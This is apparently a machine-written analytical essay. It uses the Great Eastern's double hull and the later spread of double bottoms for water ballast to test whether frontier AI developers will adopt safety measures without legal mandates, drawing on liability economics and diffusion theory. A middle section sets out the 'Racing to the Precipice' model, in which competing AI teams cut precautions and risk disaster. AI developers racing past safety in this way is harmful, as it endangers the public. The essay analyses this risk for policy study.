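# Why the Great Eastern's Double Hull Was Not Copied, and What That Predicts for Voluntary AI Safety Measures

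## The Great Eastern's double hull and the prediction drawn from it

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship, and the shipbuilder John Scott Russell built her at Millwall, London, between 1854 and 1858. She was 692 feet long, a length no ship exceeded until 1899, and 83 feet wide, with room for 4,000 passengers. From the keel to a little above the waterline she had two complete iron skins, one inside the other. In 1862 a rock tore open the outer skin, but the inner one kept her afloat.

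Popular histories add that no other ship had such a hull for a century, and that the law then required one. If so, the precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI companies will take costly safety measures before the law requires them.

### A ship sized for coal

The Eastern Steam Navigation Company was formed in January 1851 to profit from the Australian gold rush. It needed a government mail contract, but in March 1852 the contract went to a rival, P&O, which had bid higher. According to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *Great Eastern*, this left the company without a purpose until Brunel proposed a ship that could steam to Australia and back without stopping for coal. The board adopted his plan in July 1852, though the chairman and several directors resigned.

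Everything else about the ship followed from the coal she had to carry. In *Modern Shipbuilding and the Men Engaged in It* (1884), the naval architect David Pollock called fuel for the return voyage the dominant condition of her design, though he thought that coal mines opening around the world had since made carrying it pointless. She could hold 12,000 tons of coal but only 5,000 tons of cargo. She never sailed to Australia, and her later owners put her on the Atlantic, a much shorter crossing for which nobody needed a ship of that size.

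### Two skins and the space between them

An ordinary iron ship had one skin, and a hole in it let the sea straight into the holds or the engine room. The fullest description of Brunel's double hull is in *An Unsinkable Titanic* (1912) by J. Bernard Walker, the editor of *Scientific American*. Walker put the two skins 2 feet 10 inches apart. Thirty-four plates, set on edge, ran the length of the hull and tied the skins together. Crosswise plates divided the channels between them into closed cells, so that a hole in the outer skin would ideally flood only the cells behind it.

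The double hull ran under the ship and up both sides to an iron deck 8 to 10 feet above the water, depending on the ship's load, and above that deck there was only a single skin. Brunel and Scott Russell extended the inner skin to the bow to protect against icebergs, but stopped it short of the stern, where they thought it unnecessary and awkward to fit. While gangs riveted the outer hull, a man and a boy stood in the cramped gap between the skins to hold and place the rivets.

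People use the term "double hull" loosely, which is misleading here. Strictly, a double hull is two complete watertight skins along both the bottom and the sides of a ship. A double bottom has the second skin along the bottom only. The inner side skin is the part of a double hull that runs up the ship's sides above the double bottom.

Bulkheads are upright walls that divide the inside of a ship. A ship can have any number of them and still have only a single skin. A transverse bulkhead runs from one side of the ship to the other and, if watertight, stops water in one compartment from spreading along the ship. A longitudinal bulkhead runs lengthwise and, if watertight, keeps water on one side of it.

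The accounts agree about the *Great Eastern*'s two skins but disagree about her bulkheads, which were both transverse and longitudinal. Walker credited her with nine transverse bulkheads that rose 30 feet above the water, six shorter ones, two longitudinal bulkheads through the machinery spaces, and between 40 and 50 watertight compartments in all. History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications puts the tops of the transverse bulkheads 5 feet above the load line, her waterline when full. Grace's Guide's *SS Great Eastern*, a page in an online history of British industry, counts nineteen compartments. Walker's figures are the most flattering, and he wrote within weeks of the loss of the *Titanic* to persuade the public that liners should have inner skins again.

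The second skin was built for strength as well as safety. Brunel took the idea from the tubular railway bridge over the Menai Straits in Wales, and the cells stiffened a hull of unprecedented length. Walker insisted that the protection was also deliberate, pointing to early technical descriptions of the ship that mentioned icebergs and flooded compartments. He also quoted Sir William White, a leading naval architect, who had calculated that her structure was relatively lighter than that of recent steel ships of about her size. White's finding covers the whole structure, so it does not isolate the weight of the inner skin, but it suggests that she did not carry twice the iron of an ordinary ship.

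The cells between the two skins could also hold water ballast, which is sea water that steadies or weighs down a ship carrying little or no cargo. In January 1858, with the hull most of the way down its launching slope, Brunel's men pumped water into the cells so that a high tide would not float the ship too early. When they wanted her afloat, they pumped it out overnight.

### The rock off Montauk

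On 17 August 1862 the *Great Eastern* left Liverpool for New York, so heavily loaded that she drew 30 feet of water. History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications lists 1,530 passengers, while Montauk Library's *Throwback Thursday* gives 820. Her captain, Walter Paton, did not want to risk crossing the sandbar at Sandy Hook in so deep a ship, so he decided to anchor in Flushing Bay, on the other side of the city.

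At about two in the morning on 27 August, off Montauk Point at the eastern tip of Long Island, those on duty heard a rumble and the ship heeled slightly. The pilot thought she had rubbed against a shoal. An officer went below and reported no leaks. The ship steamed on to Flushing under her own power, leaning a little to port, and Captain Paton sent for a diver only after the passengers and cargo were ashore. Dan's Papers' *Our Amazing History* (2021), a local newspaper column, says that hysterical passengers heard the side of the ship rip open. That is hard to reconcile with Paton's decision to continue to his anchorage before having the hull inspected.

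The length of the gash is fairly well established, but its width is uncertain. The diver found a gash 80 feet long and 4 feet wide, and missed ten smaller splits. His measurements give an area of about 320 square feet, the lowest of the estimates. Montauk Library, following James Dugan's book *The Great Iron Ship*, gives 83 feet by 9, or nearly 750 square feet. Walker described two tears that together equaled a hole 10 feet by 80, and added that the total area of damage was probably greater than the *Titanic*'s. Grace's Guide quotes an 1886 article in *The Engineer* that gives an 83-foot hole, though the article dates the accident to 1863.

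Whatever its width, the tear let the sea into the space between the skins, which would account for the list, but the inner skin held. Dugan and *The Engineer* both placed the tear in the ship's bottom, and when she was back in Liverpool the next year, workmen dug trenches around the beached hull to reach it. This evidence suggests that the lower part of the double hull saved her. The grounding therefore tested the double bottom and is little evidence of how well the inner side skin worked.

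Accounts also differ on whether anybody could have known about the rock. Montauk Library and Grace's Guide both call it uncharted, but in History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, the pilot named the shoal on the spot as the "North east Ripps". Both may be right, because a local pilot could know the rips, patches of broken water where a tide runs over a ledge, without anyone having measured the highest point beneath them. In June 1863 a United States Coast Survey steamer spent several days taking soundings before it anchored on the rock, which suggests the hazard was not well marked. Bache, in *Report of the Superintendent of the Coast Survey*, put the rock 24 feet under water at low tide, a mile and a half from the Montauk lighthouse, and reported a recommendation to place a buoy there. According to one story, somebody later removed the rock, but US Harbors' *Navigation &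 Anchorages* still lists it, at 25 feet.

Those depths make the escape look narrower than it is usually described. At low tide, the top of the rock would have stood about 6 feet above the keel of a ship drawing 30 feet, and the gap between the Great Eastern's inner and outer hulls was less than 3 feet. The tide or the angle of impact presumably helped.

The ship was harder to repair than to save. No dry dock had been large enough for her when Brunel planned her, so he had made the middle of her bottom flat to let her sit on a timber grid on a beach. In New York, the consulting engineer Edward Renwick and his brother Henry offered to repair her afloat and to charge only if they succeeded. They built a caisson, a box 104 feet long and 15 feet wide, and chained it against the hull over the gash so that men could stay dry while working inside it. The caisson leaked until Renwick cut a channel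 around the edge, laid a fire hose in it and filled the hose with water to form a seal. Workmen reached the caisson down shafts from the deck or through manholes in the inner hull. At one point they refused to go back because they thought they had heard the ghost of a riveter lost during construction, but Paton went down and found that the noise came from a loose rope tapping on the iron.

The American Civil War had made iron plate scarce, and a two-week job took three months. According to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, the job cost the company £70,000. The Great Eastern sailed for Liverpool on 6 January 1863 with 1,200 passengers. The Board of Trade, the British ministry responsible for shipping, then insisted on a full repair that also covered the ten small splits.

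### A million pounds lost

Building the Great Eastern ruined Scott Russell's company. He ran out of money in February 1856, after the Eastern Steam Navigation Company had paid him £292,295, and a review found three-quarters of the work on the hull unfinished. The ship was too long to launch stern first, so Brunel tried to slide her into the river sideways. On the first attempt, in November 1857, she moved a few feet and a runaway windlass threw several men into the air, killing one. Hydraulic rams gradually pushed her the rest of the way, and she floated on 31 January 1858. The launch cost £170,000, a third of Brunel's estimate for the entire ship.

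A new firm, the Great Ship Company, bought her for £160,000, when the old shareholders' £20 shares were worth £2 10s. In September 1859 an explosion on her first trip killed five of the crew. Two years later she lost both paddle wheels and her rudder in a gale. She had good cargoes and made a record crossing in the summer of 1862, before the accident off Montauk. In 1863 a price war between the Cunard and Inman lines contributed to a further loss of nearly £20,000, and her owners laid her up with debts of over £142,000. In 1864 the railway engineer Daniel Gooch and two partners bought her for £25,000, about a quarter of the value of her materials and little more than a third of the Montauk repair bill. They used her to lay telegraph cables under the Atlantic, and she did this well.

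Pollock estimated that the *Great Eastern*'s owners lost a total of at least £1 million between 1853 and 1869. Walker attributed none of this loss to the double hull. He blamed thin Atlantic traffic, ports that could not load so large a ship in reasonable time, and engines that burned more than twice as much coal for their power as those of 1912. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern* also blames the harbours, along with the Suez Canal, but the canal opened only in 1869, after the £1 million had been lost. Still, to shipowners of the 1860s who considered copying her, she was the most notorious commercial failure afloat.

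### "Not seen again for 100 years"

Some reputable sources say that nobody copied the Great Eastern's double hull. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Great Eastern*, a page about a model of the ship, calls hers the first double-skinned hull and says that the feature "would not be seen again in a ship for 100 years". It adds that the feature later became compulsory for safety reasons. Grace's Guide has the same sentence almost word for word. Neither gives a source, and the similar wording suggests that one copied the other or both copied a third text, so they should probably count as one source.

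Both pages also leave "the feature" undefined. If it means the full double hull, covering both bottom and sides, the later compulsion is presumably the law on oil tankers. If a reader takes it to cover a double bottom alone, the claim is much bolder, since Walker wrote in 1912 that all merchant ships had one.

The prediction about AI takes the claim at face value. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the measures they take voluntarily. A voluntary measure here is a safety feature or practice that no law requires, including one that a company has publicly promised. Some examples:

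- testing a new model, before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks;
- publishing a safety framework, meaning rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them;
- letting outside researchers examine a model before release and publish what they find;
- guarding the files that make up a trained model against theft by a hostile government, beyond what commercial secrecy would call for;
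- delaying or withholding a model that fails its tests, while competitors go on selling theirs.

Once a law requires an AI safety measure, the measure is no longer voluntary for the companies under that law, just as a double hull stopped being a designer's choice for tankers when it became a legal requirement.

1. The double hull worked. A rock opened the outer skin and the ship reached port.
2. Shipbuilders and owners knew about it. The *Great Eastern* was no secret: in a single month of 1860 more than 140,000 people paid to go aboard her in New York.
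3. It cost money, in iron, in labour and in space inside the ship.
4. No law required it.
5. It did not spread. Other owners went without it for about a century, until a law forced them to fit it.
6. Voluntary AI safety measures are like the double hull: they reduce the risk of serious harm, the companies know about them, they cost money or time, and no law requires them.

Therefore, the argument concludes, frontier developers will mostly not adopt such measures, or will not keep them up, until a law obliges them to.

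The six premises are not quite enough to support the prediction. The argument must also assume that other owners left out the double hull *because* it cost money and no law required it. If they left it out because the one ship that had it was a financial disaster, or because a gap of nearly 3 feet on each side would have taken up too much space in a smaller ship, an AI company could face the same costs and the same absence of law and behave quite differently.

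The conclusion also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version predicts that almost no companies will adopt a given measure until a mandate requires it. The weak version predicts that companies will adopt the measures that happen to be profitable and skip or drop the rest. A company that publishes a safety framework and follows it while doing so costs little would refute the strong version but not the weak one.

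## Economic theory: when a firm pays for safety that no law requires

The weak version of the prediction is close to a truism unless we define beforehand what makes a safety measure profitable, because a historian can nearly always find some reason why a feature that spread must have been profitable. Economic theory offers a short definition that does not depend on what happened later.

### The adoption condition

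A firm that looks only to its own money will adopt a safety feature if

> cost < (accident probability × share of accidents prevented × harm the firm itself bears) + side benefit

The accident probability is the chance of an accident over the life of the ship or product. A side benefit is a gain to the owner unrelated to accidents, such as space for water ballast. Society gains from the feature if the same inequality holds when total harm replaces the firm's share. The difference between total harm and the firm's share is external harm, which falls on people other than the firm that could have prevented the accident.

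An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A safety feature costs £15,000. The ship has a 2% chance of a serious accident in her lifetime, and the feature would halve that chance. A serious accident does £2 million of harm, of which the owner bears £400,000.

| | Saving on accidents | Side benefit | Total gain | Cost | Worth fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 2% × ½ × 2,000 = 20 | none | 20 | 15 | yes |
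| Owner | 2% × ½ × 400 = 4 | none | 4 | 15 | no |
| Owner with a side benefit | 2% × ½ × 400 = 4 | 12 | 16 | 15 | yes |
| Owner liable for more of the harm | 2% × ½ × 1,600 = 16 | none | 16 | 15 | yes |

A careful owner who knows every number in the table can still do best by leaving the feature out and keeping his 15. He would include it if it brought him a side benefit of 12, or if a court made him pay the people he injures and that raised his share of the harm to 1,600.

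These remedies work differently, even though their totals match. An owner with a side benefit above 15 would fit the feature even if he thought his ship could not sink, whereas liability only sways an owner who believes the accident could happen. But a side benefit may come from only part of the feature. Suppose the feature has two halves, costing 8 and 7, each of which prevents a quarter of accidents, and the whole side benefit of 12 comes from the more expensive half. The owner gains 14 from that half and 2 from the cheaper one. He fits the more expensive half and leaves out the cheaper one, although it would cost 7 and save society 10.

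So it matters exactly which measures companies have adopted. An AI company has good commercial reasons to guard a trained model's files against rivals, and it may guard them well. It would have to pay separately for the extra protection needed to keep out a hostile government, and that protection has a much smaller commercial benefit.

### Why the firm bears so little of the harm

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treated care as something that a firm buys. Call the spending on care x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, though each extra pound buys a smaller reduction than the last. If an accident would do harm h, society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises

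> x + p(x) × h

In other words, the firm should go on spending until the last pound of care saves just a pound of expected harm. A firm that has only lawsuits to fear minimises something else:

> x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The firm takes the care that would be right for society if the harm were only q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm, and y is the firm's assets. The formula uses the smaller of h and y because a court cannot collect money that a firm does not have. In the invented example, an owner with assets of 800 and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit would expect an accident to cost him 400.

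A firm's care therefore stops rising once the possible harm exceeds its assets. The owner with 800 would take the same precautions against an accident that did 2,000 of damage as against one that did 2 million. This is probably the model's most important result for the worst accidents people fear from AI, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Limited liability protects shareholders' other property, so only the company's assets are at risk, and an owner can reduce that amount further by putting each ship in a separate company.

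Victims may also fail to sue. Shavell's main examples were health and environmental risks, where people often cannot trace the harm to its source, or the harm is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

The effect of insurance depends on what the insurer can see. If an underwriter inspects ships and charges less for the safer ones, the lower premium replaces what the owner would have saved on accidents, so he still has an incentive to make his ship safer. If the underwriter charges every ship the same, an owner who has insured 300 of his 400 bears only 100, and the feature is worth 1 to him. A firm with few assets also has little reason to insure fully, because much of the cover would go to victims it could never have paid.

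Buyers can also make a firm pay for safety, if they can recognise it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product costs 100 to make and causes its buyer 10 of harm on average, and that spending 4 more on care would cut the harm to 3. Buyers who could tell which firm was careful would choose it, because its price and expected harm total 107, against 110 for the careless firm. But buyers who know only the average danger of such products see a price of 104 beside a price of 100, so the careful firm loses its customers and soon stops being careful. Even well-informed buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. A passenger might pay extra to sail in a ship with a double hull, but somebody buying lamp oil has no such reason to care how the tanker that carried it was built.

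If lawsuits often fail to make firms pay for the harm they cause, a legal requirement may work better. Shavell assumed that a regulator cannot tell how much harm each firm might do and so must set one standard for all. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so it requires too much care from the safest firms and too little from the most dangerous. Liability avoids this problem because each firm knows its own risks. The standard works better when victims seldom sue, when firms could not pay for the harm, or when firms pose similar risks. Between the cases that favor liability and those that favor the standard, it is best to use both. The standard can then be lower than if it were used alone, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

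The same year, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, added administrative costs to the comparison and suggested that societies are broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents to the courts and regulate hazards to health and the environment. These tests conflict for AI development. Developers know much more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for the worst harm and victims might struggle to trace it, which favours regulation.

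### Prevention spreads slowly even when it pays

The adoption condition assumes that firms know the numbers and act on them. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) collected many cases in which people did not act on a good idea for years. He listed five qualities that affect how fast a new idea spreads: its advantage over what people already use, its fit with their beliefs and habits, how hard it is to understand, whether they can try it on a small scale, and whether other people can see the results.

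Safety features tend to do badly on these, particularly the last two. Rogers (2002) argued in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that actions taken now to avoid an unwanted condition later spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. The reward is also usually that nothing happens. The *Great Eastern*'s grounding was an exception, since anyone in the trade could learn that the inner skin had held. An owner also can't try a second skin on a small part of his ship, as a farmer can try new seed on one acre.

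External harm cannot fully explain the delay. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) includes burglar alarms and flood insurance among its examples, and a household that goes without them bears much of the loss itself.

The history of scurvy is a longer example of the same problem. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster took four ships toward India and gave lemon juice every day to the crew of one of them. That crew stayed healthy, but 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died by the halfway point. In 1747 the naval physician James Lind tested six remedies on sick sailors, and those who ate oranges and lemons recovered within days. The Royal Navy adopted citrus juice only in 1795, although it bore a large part of the harm through the loss of its own trained men. Rogers blamed the number of rival remedies, each with its own supporters, along with Lind's lack of standing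 and unhelpful reports from Captain Cook. He also noted that the navy readily accepted new ships and guns in the same period. The Board of Trade did not adopt a similar policy for merchant sailors until 1865.

Even an innovation with an obvious payoff takes time to spread. Rogers recounts a study of 259 Iowa farmers and their adoption of hybrid seed corn, which gave them a plainly better crop. After five years 10% had adopted it, after eight years 40%, and after thirteen years all but two farmers. The average farmer took about nine years from first hearing of the seed to deciding to use it. So a safety feature's rarity five or ten years after its invention does not alone show that it failed to pay.

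Some evidence suggests that prevention does not always put people off. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed visitors to a Finnish electricity company's website about renting a solar panel or buying solar electricity. They expected that the panels' role in preventing climate change would make people less willing to sign up. Instead, among 284 complete responses, it was the strongest influence in favour. But the respondents were not a random sample, because they chose to visit the website and answer questions about solar power, and the survey measured intentions rather than purchases. It also concerned households, which can enjoy doing good for a few euros a month, whereas a shipping company would have to justify the expense to its shareholders.

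### Restraint under the threat of a law

Firms sometimes adopt costly restraints that no law requires and that do not improve their products. One explanation is that they hope to prevent a law. Under the adoption condition, avoiding a stricter rule is a side benefit, though an unusual one because it lasts only as long as the threat of that rule.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled voluntary pollution cuts as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much to cut. Consumers then see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes effort because they have to inform themselves, find each other and agree on what to ask for. If they campaign, they and the firms lobby against each other and the government sets a rule. Finally, the firms produce and sell. A firm that cuts enough at the start can leave consumers with too little to gain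 from a campaign.

The results depend on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If it is very hard, no campaign will come and the firms have no reason to act. If it is very easy, the firms would have to cut so much to prevent a campaign that they may not try. Firms make voluntary cuts when the difficulty is between these extremes, and they do so over a wider range if they can agree on the cuts jointly. Maxwell and colleagues drew the odd conclusion that governments should hesitate before paying for consumers to take part in politics, since firms that cannot prevent a campaign may stop cutting voluntarily, leaving both sides worse off.

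For evidence, Maxwell and colleagues looked at seventeen toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used membership of conservation groups in each state as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found lower releases where a larger share of people were members, after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself makes people join. State release rates converged over the period, except in Montana, where they did not fall.

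This is decent evidence that firms respond to pressure, but less clear evidence that they respond to the prospect of a law. A state with many conservationists also has customers, employees and neighbours who dislike pollution. And although no law required companies to cut their releases, the period began with a federal requirement to disclose them publicly. Maxwell and colleagues thought this requirement had strengthened the threat of a law, but it also let everyone else judge companies by their releases.

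Another limit of the model, which matters more for AI, is that Maxwell and colleagues assumed the voluntary cuts are binding, for instance because a firm has built them into its machinery. A ship's inner skin fits this assumption because owners don't remove it when Parliament loses interest, but a company can weaken a published promise to test models before release once the threat of a law has passed.

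In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argued that businesses can prevent stricter public rules by adopting modest ones of their own. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) suggested that official voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. If so, a signing ceremony for voluntary commitments could mean that no law is coming.

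Some firms cut emissions before any law requires it because they want such a law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes an Alcoa executive explaining why the aluminium company had testified in favour of compulsory climate legislation. Alcoa had already reduced its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, and he wanted the law to take such reductions into account when emissions permits were handed out. A frontier AI developer with an expensive testing programme could similarly want its competitors to be forced to set one up.

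### A race in which safety costs the lead

When firms are competing to be first, the cost of a safety feature depends on how close the nearest rival is, rather than being fixed as assumed so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this situation, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e = 0 and as bad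 as a disaster when e = 1.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is 2, the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping precautions. When µ is close to 0, skill barely matters and the teams take no precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

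If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most and sufficiently strong ones do not cut it at all. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it holds back, it expects s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can go no higher without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6.

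With µ at 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner among many teams is less likely to be weak. (With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.) Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to this complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now publish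 test scores for each new model, which must have moved them some way toward the bottom row. But this result concerns knowledge of capability, so it is no argument against companies publishing what precautions they take.

Liability would add little deterrence in this race, because a disaster already wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain. The teams still cut safety because a careful team may lose to a careless one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore turned to other remedies: building trust between teams, merging them, or agreements to slow down together.

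The model leaves out a good deal. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams need some safety to make a system work in the real world. This seems partly right. An AI system that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so the safety work that fixes it has the side benefit of improving the product. The objection applies much less to testing whether a system could help somebody make a weapon, since a system can fail that test and still sell well. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator, which the model lacks.

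The analysis also assumes a single race, with one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas AI companies release many models and can learn from small accidents. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a more realistic version could play out over time, with vaguer knowledge of capabilities and enmity that varies between teams. Enmity might also be lower than talk of a race suggests, if a company that comes second can still be quite profitable. The percentages in the table are therefore worth little as forecasts. The directions of the effects are more believable, especially that a company gives up more by being safe when a rival is close.

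### Five predictions

If the theory is right, records of ships, other products and AI companies should show the following.

1. Features with a large side benefit spread without a mandate, though perhaps over a decade or more, and owners fit the part that brings the benefit while leaving out the rest. A costly feature that spread widely although it did nothing except protect strangers would count against this.
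2. Uptake rises when owners have to pay for more of the harm, even if no law requires the feature itself. Tanker owners facing heavier oil-spill liability are an obvious test. Firms whose assets are small beside the possible harm should respond least.
3. Among features that protect the customer, those that buyers can see, or that an inspector they trust can vouch for, spread faster than equally effective ones hidden inside the product.
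4. Voluntary measures multiply when a law looks likely but avoidable. When the threat fades, firms keep what they have built into their equipment and weaken what they have only promised.
5. Where firms race to be first, measures that cost time or performance give way as a rival draws level. Measures that cost only money last longer, even if they are quite expensive.

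## Shipbuilding records: which parts of the double hull spread before 1912

The double hull is a good test of the first prediction because its two parts were worth very different amounts to an owner. The cells along the bottom could carry water ballast, which works best low in a ship and replaces sand or gravel that the owner would otherwise have to buy. The inner side skin brought no such saving and narrowed the holds. Shipping records of the period show that the double bottom became common in ocean steamers within ten years of 1876, while the inner side skin appeared only in partial form. This contradicts the story that both parts vanished together.

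### From Scott Russell to the *Fenton*

In 1854 Scott Russell began pressing for ships' main stiffening to run lengthwise, like the plates between the *Great Eastern*'s two skins. Builders of iron ships mostly stiffened hulls with crosswise ribs, as in wooden ships. According to Pollock, lengthwise framing won a good deal of scientific favour, but "pecuniary and other kinds of considerations" kept it out of general use.

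Pollock did not explain the financial considerations. He gave two other reasons. Few ships were yet long enough to need the extra strength, and builders were perhaps reluctant to give up familiar methods. Neither reason is an objection to the second skin as protection. The "perhaps" is Pollock's own, so he seems to have been guessing at what the builders thought.

The navy adopted the idea first. Edward Reed, its Chief Constructor, built ironclad warships with bracket frames, in which short plates joined the outer bottom to an inner one. Pollock thought merchant builders owed their later progress largely to these warships and the example of the *Great Eastern*. The method spread from the Admiralty's dockyards to the merchant yards of England's east coast, and then to the Clyde.

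The merchant version was the cellular double bottom. Lengthwise and crosswise plates connected its inner and outer skins, much as in the lower part of Brunel's hull, but the inner skin stopped at the bilges, the curves where the bottom turns up into the sides. Watertight seams joined it to the outer skin there.

The early examples are few and scattered. Some authorities of Pollock's day credited the *Sentinel*, which Palmer's yard at Jarrow built in 1860, with the main features of the system. Others pointed to the *Scio* and the *Assyria*, which a yard near Genoa built in 1874. Pollock dated the system's steady spread from the *Fenton*, built by Austin & Hunter of Sunderland in 1876. In March 1878 John Inglis, a Glasgow builder, sent plans for several cellular-bottomed ships to Lloyd's Register, which inspected and classed ships. Denny of Dumbarton took up the system about the same time.

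### A hundred steamers by 1880

William John, who then worked for Lloyd's Register, gave the best count early in 1880. He recalled that by the autumn of 1877 builders had produced only two or three small steamers with cellular bottoms, apart from Scott Russell's early ones. He now put the number built or under construction at one hundred, totalling about 200,000 tons. By comparison, Britain added about 485,000 tons of new iron and steel ships to its register in 1879. John thought that most merchant steamers might have cellular bottoms within a very few years. In 1884 Pollock judged that about half of the ocean steamers then under construction had them.

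These figures vary in reliability. John saw builders' plans as part of his job, but he gave round numbers and counted only bottoms built on the lengthwise principle. Many other steamers had ballast tanks on top of an ordinary bottom, usually for part of the ship's length, which also gave some protection. Pollock's "half" is an informed estimate for new ships, so the share of all ships afloat must have been much lower. When Walker wrote in 1912 that *all* merchant ships had double bottoms, he was thinking mainly of liners and may not have checked all the small coastal ships.

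Even so, there is little doubt that the double bottom was spreading. The share of new ocean steamers built with one rose from almost nothing to about half in the eight years after the *Fenton*, slightly faster than Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid corn. Counting from the launch of the *Great Eastern*, it took twenty-six years to reach half. A shipowner could truthfully have said in 1870 that nobody was copying the *Great Eastern*'s double bottom, but by 1885 that would have been plainly wrong.

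### What it cost to sail empty

The coal trade had the most to gain. Colliers brought coal to London from Newcastle and Sunderland and seldom found a cargo for the trip home, so they had to take on ballast. *Ballast* (Adkins and Adkins, 2024) reports figures that the journalist Henry Mayhew gathered in 1849 and 1850. A collier needed 80 tons on average, mostly sand and gravel from the bed of the Thames. Four men shovelled it aboard at ten tons an hour or more, for sixpence a ton.

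At those rates a collier could lose eight hours and pay £2 for the shovelling alone. Her owner also had to buy the gravel, and on the Tyne somebody had to dig it out before she could load coal. In 1848 the London ballast monopoly put 615,619 tons aboard 11,234 ships. According to Blickle's history *Ballast* (2025), ballast for the 140-ton *Heart of Oak* cost more than £20 when she visited London and Newcastle in September and October 1806. Her owners then paid a seaman between £3 and £5 a month.

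A steamer with a double bottom could take on sea water as ballast for free and pump it out with its own steam power. Blickle dates the first commercial use of water ballast to the 1850s and argues that it needed both metal hulls and steam power to be profitable. Water ballast then took decades to mature, and solid ballast remained in use into the twentieth century.

Benjamin Martell, a naval architect who studied water-ballast steamers in the 1870s, calculated that water ballast would save an average cargo steamer £250 a voyage, or £1,000 a year over four voyages, as Marine Review (1901) reported. His example was a steamer that unloaded in the Mediterranean and went on empty to the Black Sea to fetch grain. By Pollock's account, a 4,000-ton steamer in the early 1880s cost £3,570 more in steel than in iron. Even if a double bottom had added that much to a ship's price, Martell's saving would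 have repaid it in less than four years.

On those numbers, the side benefit alone satisfies the adoption condition, and the owner gets protection from rocks at no extra cost. The £1,000 saving applies to a ship that sails one leg of every voyage empty, and a liner that filled her holds both ways would have saved much less. Marine Review later wrote that in 1880 shipping people did not generally appreciate how much water ballast could save them.

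Sailing ships are a useful comparison because rocks were just as dangerous to them, but they had no engine to drive the pumps. Before 1877, some small ones on the Tyne, which took coal to Spain and brought back ore, carried about 150 tons of water ballast that their crews pumped by hand. Two years later, A. M'Millan & Son of Dumbarton gave a large sailing ship a cellular bottom for more than 300 tons of water, with a small steam engine to pump it. Pollock expected others to follow.

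Sailing ships mostly did not adopt ballast tanks. In 1880 the shipbuilder Henry Foxton Craggs proposed a tank that could also hold cargo, and his firm fitted it successfully in the *Isabel Craggs*. Yet in 1901, according to *Marine Review*, the average sailing ship still used rubbish as ballast. Ballast tanks thus spread only where they easily saved money. This is fairly good evidence that savings drove their spread, but the sailing trade was also shrinking. The number of British sailing vessels over 50 tons fell from 15,553 in 1854 to 11,569 in 1880, and owners in a declining trade may not invest in anything new.

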